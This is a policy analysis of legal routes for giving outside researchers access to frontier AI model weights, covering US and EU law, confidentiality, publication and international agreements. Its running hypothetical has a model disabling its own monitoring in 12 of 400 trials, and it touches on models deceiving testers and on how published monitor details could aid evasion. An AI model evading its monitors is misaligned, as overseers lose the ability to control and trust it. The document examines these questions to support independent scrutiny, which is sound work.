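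Notice also doesn't always defeat a takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that by choosing to sell raisins, growers had accepted a duty to give up part of their crop. The Supreme Court disagreed and distinguished *Monsanto*, noting that raisins are "not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier model is surely closer to a dangerous pesticide, but a developer could still argue that selling software is an ordinary right, not a benefit the government can grant in exchange for trade secrets.

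### A room at the developer's offices

Physical entry raises a separate property problem, which depends heavily on who enters. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule was automatically a taking, however small the economic harm, because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land.

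A university team that worked in a developer's building for eight weeks would look a lot like the organisers. The Court said its ruling didn't threaten ordinary government inspections, and that the government may require access as a condition of a licence or permit if the access is related and proportionate to the risk. Compelled access is therefore much easier to justify for official testers than for academics.

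The team could avoid this problem by working through a secure connection or in a room that the broker runs. Congress could also make access a condition of a licence, or pay the owner for the room the team uses, since a taking is lawful if the government pays compensation.

Payment for ordinary access needn't be large. At $2 per chip per hour, the eight Nvidia H100s needed to run Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $21,500 for eight weeks, though a newer model might need many more chips. A leak of the weights would be far more expensive, since a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Supervised access leaves the developer's secret intact, but a leak could destroy most of its value. The law should therefore specify who pays after a leak, and the broker would need insurance or government backing.

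### Is opening a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Rules on commercial speech (roughly, speech connected with a sale) face intermediate scrutiny, so the government must show that they directly serve a substantial interest and aren't more extensive than necessary. Other compelled speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a closely tailored rule, and few laws survive it.

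xAI's First Amendment claim was stronger than its property claim. AB 2013 covers 12 topics, such as the sources of the data, its approximate size and whether it includes personal information. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that wasn't enough to block the law.

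xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force.

Even if California wins, the reasoning may not help with an unreleased model, because it has no customers to inform. The broker would do better to rely on the difference between publishing information and giving it to officials. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* interprets *Stolfi* to mean that requirements to report to the government face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they compel the company to make a political or ideological statement. An order to open a file of numbers does not require the company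 to make such a statement.

A climate ruling on November 9 shows that compelled speech is harder to defend when it concerns matters remote from a company's own business. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that requiring them to report emissions by suppliers and customers was probably unconstitutional, because those emissions are too remote. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary.

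The court also found that California probably can't require companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. It objected that companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and make value judgements on a disputed political subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

This could weaken laws that make AI developers publish forecasts of catastrophic risk. A court might distinguish these forecasts from predictions about climate policy, because a developer's tests of its own model are more concrete. But an access order avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't have to express an opinion and the researchers reach their own conclusions. The court gave weight to studies in which companies that had to report their own emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 percent,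 so to help defend an access order, legislators should collect examples of outside researchers finding faults that developers had missed.

Giving access is also probably not speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that withheld federal money from universities that refused to host military recruiters on the same terms as other recruiters. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that hosting recruiters didn't mean agreeing with them. Similarly, a developer that gives a critical academic access to its model doesn't endorse the academic's findings.

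*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The argument starts from *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over an academic's encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel protected source code that cryptographers used to exchange ideas, but didn't extend that protection to the version that only a machine reads. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Weights still fit the unprotected category well, since even specialists can't simply read them.

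A ban on release until researchers have had access would raise a harder question, because it might stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think the courts would probably allow a government approval process for models with proper procedural safeguards, even if they treated models as speech. The usual standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, which requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the film is unprotected speech.

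A two-year research project can't meet a short deadline. So if Congress made access a condition of release, the developer should satisfy that condition by admitting the research team, without having to wait for the results.

### Who may issue the order?

Courts increasingly expect an agency to show that Congress clearly gave it the power it claims. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of ambiguous laws.

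Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden used it to require AI reporting. LawAI considered the public arguments against that use legally dubious, but it also found the demand for continuing reports unusual, since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. The Commerce Department had last used the power to survey the AI sector in 1994. An order to let academics experiment on unreleased weights would go much further than surveys or continuing reports, and a court could reasonably ask why Congress had never mentioned such access if it meant to authorize it.

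Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system needs new legislation, and compelled research access surely does too. The statute should state explicitly that the agency may order a developer to give approved researchers access to model weights, including those of unreleased models.

If the broker is a private body, Congress also has to limit the power it delegates to that body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them. The Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a fund for telephone and internet service. A private company calculates how much the fund needs, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final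 decision.

Horse racing is a closer parallel because a private body also investigated businesses there. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over racetrack safety and doping. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the scheme down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the court accepted the rules but rejected the authority's power to enforce them. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

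A private broker could therefore vet researchers, rank proposals and draft an access order, as long as an agency could reject or change its advice. The agency should sign the order, and government lawyers should enforce it. People who work for rival developers should not help choose whose model to open, since a similar problem arose in *Carter Coal*. The FRONTIER Act already leaves enforcement to attorneys general, but the private assessor decides what to request.

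### European limits

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains similar protections, but European courts tend to ask whether an interference is proportionate instead of sorting it into categories. Article 7 protects private life and the home, and courts have extended it to business premises. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it leaves their essence intact, serves a genuine public interest and goes no further than necessary.

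For a model, the answer depends mostly on the depth of access. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, queries were enough to measure unfair treatment, so an order to open the weights for that purpose would probably be disproportionate. Such an order would be easier to justify in a search for a hidden objective, since the team with API access missed the one in the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite.

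The EU's Court of Justice upheld compelled access for outsiders in *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to football matches, but EU law required it to let other channels show short clips in their news. Sky could charge no more than the extra cost of providing access, which was zero in that case. The court found that the public's interest in information outweighed the burden on the business. The property claim failed partly because Sky had bought the rights after the EU adopted the rule, much as advance notice weakened Monsanto's later claims.

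The closest precedent is Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, in which it objected to several resulting duties, including data access for vetted researchers. In November 2025 the EU's General Court accepted that this access interferes with the protection of confidential information, but found it justified, partly because of the vetting and strict security conditions. Amazon said it would appeal. Model weights are much more valuable than most platform data, so an AI law would need stronger safeguards.

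EU law is less strict than US law about when court review must happen. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission doesn't need a judge's permission to inspect a company, because the courts can fully review the inspection afterwards. A developer would have about two months to challenge an access decision, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the decision.

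The same case shows why purpose matters. Before the inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a second, unrelated suspicion. The officials found documents about that suspicion, and the Court annulled the later inspections that followed from those documents. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a large request for information because the Commission's reasons were too vague. An evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act would face the same kind of review, so the Commission couldn't safely order access to examine a stated risk and then let a university team investigate something else.

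Courts can also adjust how an examination takes place. In 2020 the General Court's president ordered the Commission to view Facebook's most sensitive personal documents in a virtual data room, with Facebook's lawyers present. A similar room could let researchers inspect weights without taking a copy.

### One order, two recipients

Suppose a US agency orders a developer to give visitors access to the weights of an unreleased model for eight weeks, at the developer's offices, so they can study whether the model deceives its testers. In one version the visitors are government testers, and in the other they are a university team that proposed the study.

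| Objection | Government testers | University team | What the law should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Weak if the developer can go to a judge first | Stronger, because outsiders must serve the order's purpose | Research as a stated purpose; review before compliance |
| Entry to premises | Weak, as an ordinary inspection | Much stronger after *Cedar Point* | Remote access, a broker's secure room, a licence condition or payment |
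| Trade secrets | Moderate; officials face criminal penalties for leaks | Stronger, because academics may move to rivals or publish | Advance notice, confidentiality and compensation for leaks |
| Speech | Weak | Almost as weak, since the team speaks for itself | No duty on the developer to endorse or explain the findings |
| Delegation | Weak if the statute is clear | Stronger if a private broker makes the decision | An agency that can overrule the broker and signs the order |

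Property objections grow the most when the state compels access for academics rather than officials. Judges are used to officials entering businesses, and officials don't usually compete with the companies they inspect. University researchers have their own career interests, and some may later work for a rival. The government would also have to explain why it needs academics when it could send its own staff. Legislators could answer this by stating in the statute that official testers can't cover every important question and that independent results have their own value.

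In the EU, the Commission can already order something close to the first version. If a new law allowed the second, the Commission would have to show why that team and that depth of access were necessary. The Amazon judgment suggests that careful vetting and security could be enough.

### The university team's request

Neither the US Constitution nor the EU Charter rules out access for the team. The safest American order would rest on a statute that names researchers and model weights, come from an agency and let the developer go to a judge before complying. The team would work remotely or in the broker's secure room, and the government would pay the developer's costs. The hardest case would be an unreleased model trained before the law passed, because the developer could say it had no warning.

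The law could also let the team publish its conclusions, since they would be the team's own speech. Publishing the weights, or enough detail to rebuild them, would probably be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality.

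## How would trade secrets and findings be protected once a broker holds them?

Existing law would protect most of the secrets a developer shares with a broker, at least in the United States and the EU. It is harder to stop the same rules from keeping researchers' findings secret too. Neither of the main US bills gives outside researchers a right to publish, and one lets the developer indefinitely block disclosure of anything it has shared.

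Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and records in an internal report that the model switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 400 trials. The report also includes the prompts that triggered this and describes how the monitor works. A broker obtains the report and passes it to a university team, which wants to write about it.

Rivals could copy the monitor's design, so it is a trade secret. Attackers could use the prompts. The figure of 12 in 400 is of little use to either group. It could embarrass the developer, but it is what the public most needs to know. Good rules would keep the design and prompts secret and make the figure public.

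### The default American rules

If the broker is a federal agency, anyone can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

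The whole report, including the figure, would probably qualify for Exemption 4, because developers keep such results private and a bad one could reduce their sales. The exemption applies regardless of the public's interest in the information. Since 2016, an agency can withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees that releasing it would cause harm, but judges have disagreed about what counts as harm to a business.

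The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Officials may choose to release some records that are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, but the Trade Secrets Act normally bars them from releasing anything covered by Exemption 4. If an agency plans to release a company's information, it usually has to warn the company, which can sue to stop the release.

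Public-records requests are therefore a small threat to developers. The Information reported that the government refused to release its AI testing framework, which suggests that officials are more likely to release too little than too much.

FOIA would not cover a private broker's files unless an agency took possession of them. The Trade Secrets Act generally would not apply to the broker's staff either, so the developer would have to rely on a contract and ordinary trade secret law.

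### What the two bills would change

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House bill to put CAISI into law, and the July House text of the FRONTIER Act would both add to these default rules.

| | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt from FOIA | Anything a developer or evaluator shares with the center for its work | Assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary holds |
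| Who publishes | Nobody, without consent from the source of the information | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Reasons for withholding | The source needs none | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy |
| Who can challenge the secrecy | Nobody | The Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
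| Can regulators use the information? | Not to regulate a related activity of the company | Yes |

Under H.R. 9363, the developer could share its report with the center and keep every page secret, including the figure. The director may publish the center's own evaluations. If the center ran the 400 trials itself, the director could probably publish the result, because it wouldn't have come from the developer. The bill doesn't specify whether the director could publish an evaluation that relied on the developer's report, so a cautious director would ask the developer's permission first.

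The ban on publication doesn't specify whom it binds. It could well cover a university team that received the report from the center, but the bill sets no penalty for a leak.

The bar on regulatory use makes companies more willing to show the center a bad result, because they need not fear that a regulator will use it to impose a new restriction. The bar applies to federal, state, local and tribal governments, so it would still cover a report that leaves the center. This matters because CAISI's staff have an informal reporting line to the White House, according to PBS News.

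A regulator that can already demand the report from the developer could still do so, because the bill leaves existing reporting duties unchanged. But it's unclear whether "regulate" includes suing the developer or refusing to buy its models. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats has a similar but more precise bar. It explicitly mentions enforcement actions, and it lets agencies use what they learn when they write cybersecurity rules. A broker's statute should also distinguish enforcement from rulemaking. If ten developers' reports show that a type of monitor fails, the government should be able to act on the pattern without punishing the companies that reported it.

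Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's report would be supporting material for a licensed assessor's report. The public would see only the assessor's report, with the developer's redactions. The developer could redact only as far as "reasonably necessary", and would have to describe and justify what it removed.

The ground for redaction most open to abuse is "risk-prevention mechanisms". A monitor is such a mechanism, so the developer could redact the 12 in 400 figure because it reveals how often the monitor fails. The assessor could reply that the figure doesn't help anyone defeat the monitor. If an eligible official asked for a review, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted report in private. A developer that then refused to restore the figure would risk the bill's daily fines. But neither the assessor nor a journalist could ask for a review.

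Two drafting gaps could worry developers. The bill's FOIA exemption covers only its section on independent verification. The yearly audits, transparency reports and incident reports are in another section, so the government's unredacted copies would depend on Exemption 4 for protection. The bill also doesn't limit redactions in those documents to what is "reasonably necessary" or set a procedure for reviewing them.

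The other gap is in how the FRONTIER Act cites FOIA. Since 2009, any new law that exempts records from FOIA has had to cite the specific FOIA paragraph on such exemptions. H.R. 9363 does this, but the FRONTIER Act cites only the section. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an exemption works without the paragraph citation. Congress could fix the gap by adding the paragraph number to the bill.

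### If the researcher finds a danger

Suppose the developer is about to release the model, and the team concludes from the report that its monitoring doesn't work.

Under H.R. 9363, the team could tell the center about the danger, but the center couldn't stop the release, and it would need the developer's consent to publish the report. The director could send an assessment directly to the National Security Council. But the bar on regulatory use has no exception for emergencies, so officials might know about the danger and be unable to use the report against it. This is the worst flaw in the clause, and one sentence letting officials use the information to prevent serious imminent harm would fix it.

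The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point. It requires an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. A team working as the assessor's subcontractor arguably has the same duty.

Researchers outside the assessment could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, which is open to the public. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports, but only "may" review the public's. The 12 trials might not count as an incident, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring but excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. California's SB 53 is also narrow, and Goyal and colleagues point out that even July's break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger its reporting requirement.

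Neither bill protects a researcher from being sued or losing access for raising safety concerns. A 2016 federal law gives some protection to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover a researcher who reports that a model was released with a weak monitor, because such a release may not violate any law.

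A broker's founding statute should extend that protection to warnings about serious dangers, even when no one has broken the law. No contract could then stop researchers from warning a named government office. A private warning reveals far less than publication, so developers would have little reason to object.

### How the government lends out statistical data

The US government already lets academics use confidential business data. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), first passed in 2002, agencies can collect information under a promise to use it only for statistics. Without the supplier's consent, they can't use it for anything else or release it in a form that identifies the supplier.

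An agency can make an outside researcher its "agent", with the same duties as its staff. An agent who wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Trade Secrets Act carries at most one year in prison and doesn't cover an ordinary visiting academic.

A 2018 law made the statistical agencies share an application process, so researchers can find and apply for restricted datasets from 16 agencies and units on one website. The law also requires common criteria for approval, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. A model access broker would need all of these, but H.R. 9363 includes none of them.

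Many approved researchers work in secure data centers that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. They swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, and before their results leave the system, staff check them for anything that would identify a person or company.

The Census Bureau's history also shows how a limit on use can fail. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, because the law protected only the copies the Bureau held. Congress extended the protection to companies' own copies the next year. For an AI broker, the limit should cover only the broker's copy and anything made from it. If it also covered the developer's copy, a developer could hide a damaging test from courts and regulators by sending it to the broker.

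The system also can't settle what researchers may publish. An economist who studies wages at 5,000 firms doesn't need to name any of them, but a finding that one developer's monitor fails is of little use without the developer's name. A broker should therefore copy the application process, the oath and the check on results, but let researchers identify the company. Reviewers should look for secrets and dangerous details, and not interfere with the conclusions.

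Five years in prison is a reasonable maximum penalty for selling the monitor's design to a rival, but fear of prosecution could stop an honest academic from publishing a result that might contain a secret. The offence should therefore cover only wilful disclosure, and a researcher who has passed the broker's check should be safe from prosecution.

If the team works at a public university, anyone could also request the developer's report under the state's public-records law, which may have different exemptions from FOIA. A federal statute could override the state law, but it would be simpler to keep the report on the broker's system so that the university never holds a copy.

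### The European rules

In the EU, once the Commission had the report, Article 78 of the AI Act would require the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect any trade secrets, confidential business information and source code in it. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deleting data early improves security but could prevent another team from checking a result.

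Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds officials and committee members to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. The European Commission's July regulation extends this duty to the independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models. The Commission must also assess experts' information security before appointing them, and may dismiss those who fail to maintain it.

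The public can ask for the report under a 2001 regulation on access to EU documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Unlike Exemption 4, this test weighs the public interest, but requesters seldom win on that ground.

EU law gives an expert who finds a danger somewhat more protection than an American researcher has. Article 78 of the AI Act preserves the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest. The EU's whistleblower rules have also applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they cover contractors as well as employees. If the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, a whistleblower may go public without first reporting it to the authorities. But the whistleblower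 must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the law, so the rules might not cover a danger that breaks no law.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and a likely breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

### Showing secrets only to named outsiders

When the Commission considers fining a developer, the developer has a right to see the evidence, which may include its rivals' secrets. Under the July regulation, the Commission shows the unredacted files only to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer. These advisers can't share the contents with the developer and can use them only for the case. The Commission may require them to read some files at its offices. If an adviser joins the developer or a competitor within three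 years of the investigation, the adviser must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the files.

Academics can't use this arrangement, because it exists only for the defence of an accused developer, but a broker could adapt it. The broker could name the researchers, limit them to a single purpose and require them to give notice of new jobs for three years. This would address much of the fear that they will take secrets to a rival. A research version would still need a publication rule, because the advisers never publish anything.

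The same regulation has a useful procedure for disputed secrets. The Commission can make a company justify each confidentiality claim, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. If the Commission decides that something isn't secret, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but the disclosure must wait at least another week, which gives the company a little time to go to court.

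This procedure applies to documents in proceedings over fines, but a broker should copy it for research papers. Two weeks is fast enough for a paper about a model that may soon be obsolete, and the procedure requires the developer to defend its claims.

### Who controls the final draft?

Developers and evaluators have been arguing in private about these protections. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking such control in the talks. The two sides also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

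A person who knew about the companies' past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. In the developer's report, for example, the monitor's design is both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the monitor can be fixed.

According to Stan's summary of the story, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A contract seen by Reuters states that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, at least some developers can accept a broad right to publish.

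METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried several publication terms this year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version of its Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the researchers made only minor changes after its feedback.

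The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix that describes in detail how the company monitors its models. Outside reviewers read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The public knows about this assessment only because the reviewers could read the full version and disclose what they concluded.

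Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A broker should guarantee at least these terms, which protect the developer's secrets while helping readers judge how far to trust the conclusion.

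Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so safety standards can't rest on judgements that outsiders can't examine. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants largely agree on how to audit. AI evaluators don't yet have that agreement, so other researchers need to see enough evidence to dispute their conclusions.

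Developers' strongest reply is about safety more than profit. Published details of a monitor could help attackers evade it, and a future model might learn them from its training data. That justifies withholding the prompts and the design, perhaps until the developer has fixed the problem, but it doesn't justify withholding the figure.

A workable rule would give the developer 30 days to propose redactions, with a reason for each. Permitted reasons would include trade secrets and dangerous details, but not embarrassment. The broker would decide, and the developer would have two weeks to challenge the decision in court. If the developer missed the deadline, the team could publish. For our report, the team could state that the model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 400 trials, describe the monitor in general terms and withhold the prompts.

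### What privacy-preserving technology can replace

Technology can reduce how much the developer has to reveal. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers ask questions about data or a model they never see. A researcher submits code, the owner approves it and runs it on the private system, and the researcher receives only the answer.

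The video platform Dailymotion used the software to let outside researchers test whether its recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion then ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the platform didn't disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real data, the project avoided an extensive legal review.

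The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, and Anthropic tried a more ambitious version. The institute wanted to keep its biology questions secret, and Anthropic wanted to keep its model's weights secret. They put both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it has run. Each side approved the code in advance. Once everything was loaded, the evaluation took less than two hours.

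However, this was a trial run using public questions and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with public weights. Beers and Toner expect the largest frontier models to need significant engineering work, though they think the basic research problems are solved.

The method could replace many nondisclosure agreements and some secure rooms. It suits a team that wants to run a fixed set of tests, or to count how often a monitor fails across a million logged conversations. It would suit our team less well, because a written report has to be read. Researchers who study a model's internals often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so needing approval for every step would slow them down badly.

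Answers can also leak secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary queries to extract training data or train a copy of the model, so the broker would still need to limit the number of queries and check the results. An enclave's certificate proves which code ran, but doesn't by itself prove that the developer loaded the right model. OpenMined has proposed checks for this.

The technology can't force a developer to accept a question, and in every deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. They conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses, and that legislation could require them to accept important research. A broker's statute could do this by letting the broker make the final decision on each question after the developer has had a chance to object. It would still have to provide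 the right to publish and the penalties for leaks.

### The university team's request

Confidentiality rules might remove the developer's best reason for refusing the university team access to the weights, though they wouldn't give the team access by themselves. The team could work in an enclave or the broker's secure room, under an oath backed by criminal penalties, and leave with only the results the broker had checked.

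The team could publish its findings if the law gave the broker, not the developer, the final decision on redactions. Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act does this, and the EU's appointed experts have no right to publish their findings.

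## What could an international agreement provide?

An international agreement could help a broker place researchers with developers in other countries, and it would be harder for one government to cancel than a national programme. But it would seldom give the broker power over a company, because it binds only governments, and each must then pass a law to bind its own companies. No current AI agreement gives outside researchers a right to examine a model. Chemical weapons inspections are the best precedent for getting foreigners into a private company, although inspectors are allowed to disclose very little of what they see.

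### Agreements between national institutes

On April 1, 2024, the British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI institutes "intend to" share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which needs no special access. They would share information only as far as national laws and contracts allow, so a developer could stop the American institute from passing on its secrets by prohibiting this in their contract.

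UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the memorandum of understanding (MOU) also includes sharing access to models, which the official summary doesn't mention. In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute under the MOU. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but only because the companies had agreed. The MOU helped the two governments coordinate their access but didn't give either a right to it.

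The British government's website still carries the summary in late 2026, though both institutes have since changed their names. The summary gives neither side a remedy if the other stops cooperating.

### The network of institutes

A wider network, formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China isn't a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members made the UK the coordinator after a meeting in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

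The network mostly works on methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul this year and completed their first guide for third-party evaluators, which explains how to choose benchmarks, compare results, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs. These skills are useful once an evaluator has access to a model, but they don't help anyone get that access. A companion paper by the French institute treats limited access as a constraint to plan around, like a shortage of time or computing power.

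Another companion paper, from Canada, could help a broker write its publication rules. It argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards.

The network could also agree, without a treaty, on a common application form and background check, so that a team vetted by the Canadian institute wouldn't have to start again in Japan. Members would still have national interests to protect. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

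### Declarations and the UN scientific panel

Political declarations involve more countries but usually promise less. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that developers of the most capable models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing. In May 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Neither text gives anyone the right to demand access to a model. The US and the UK declined to sign the declaration from the next summit, held in Paris in 2025.

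The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis, a General Assembly resolution from August 2025, but no more power over companies. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Their job is to synthesise existing research on AI's non-military opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly report that doesn't prescribe policies. The mandate doesn't include testing models or asking developers for access.

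The panel could still help a broker by listing important questions that nobody can answer from published evidence. The broker could then give priority to research proposals that address them.

### A convention that leaves the details to each state

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty requires each party to adopt "legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out. Parties must apply its obligations to AI that public authorities use. For private companies, each party may either apply those obligations or take other suitable measures, and must declare its choice.

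The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that declarations under the treaty already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The same developer could therefore have different duties in each place.

Several clauses come close to requiring access. Parties must, "where appropriate", require testing before a system's first use, but the treaty doesn't specify who does the testing. They must ensure that documents about systems that could significantly affect human rights reach the bodies authorised to see them. Each party must also have an independent oversight body with the powers and expertise to do its job. A government could cite these clauses when proposing a law that lets its oversight body examine models and bring in academics,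 but the treaty doesn't oblige it to pass one.

The treaty would help least with unreleased models. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. But its clause on exchanging information covers risks that arise in research, so governments could warn each other about an unreleased model.

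By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU isn't a member, so at least three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. The treaty would take effect about three months later.

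### A draft treaty with inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete draft of a much stronger treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans because it could cause human extinction. The US and China would lead the treaty's members and form its first executive council.

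The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the draft's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. The treaty would therefore stop most frontier development and leave researchers with mainly older and smaller models to study.

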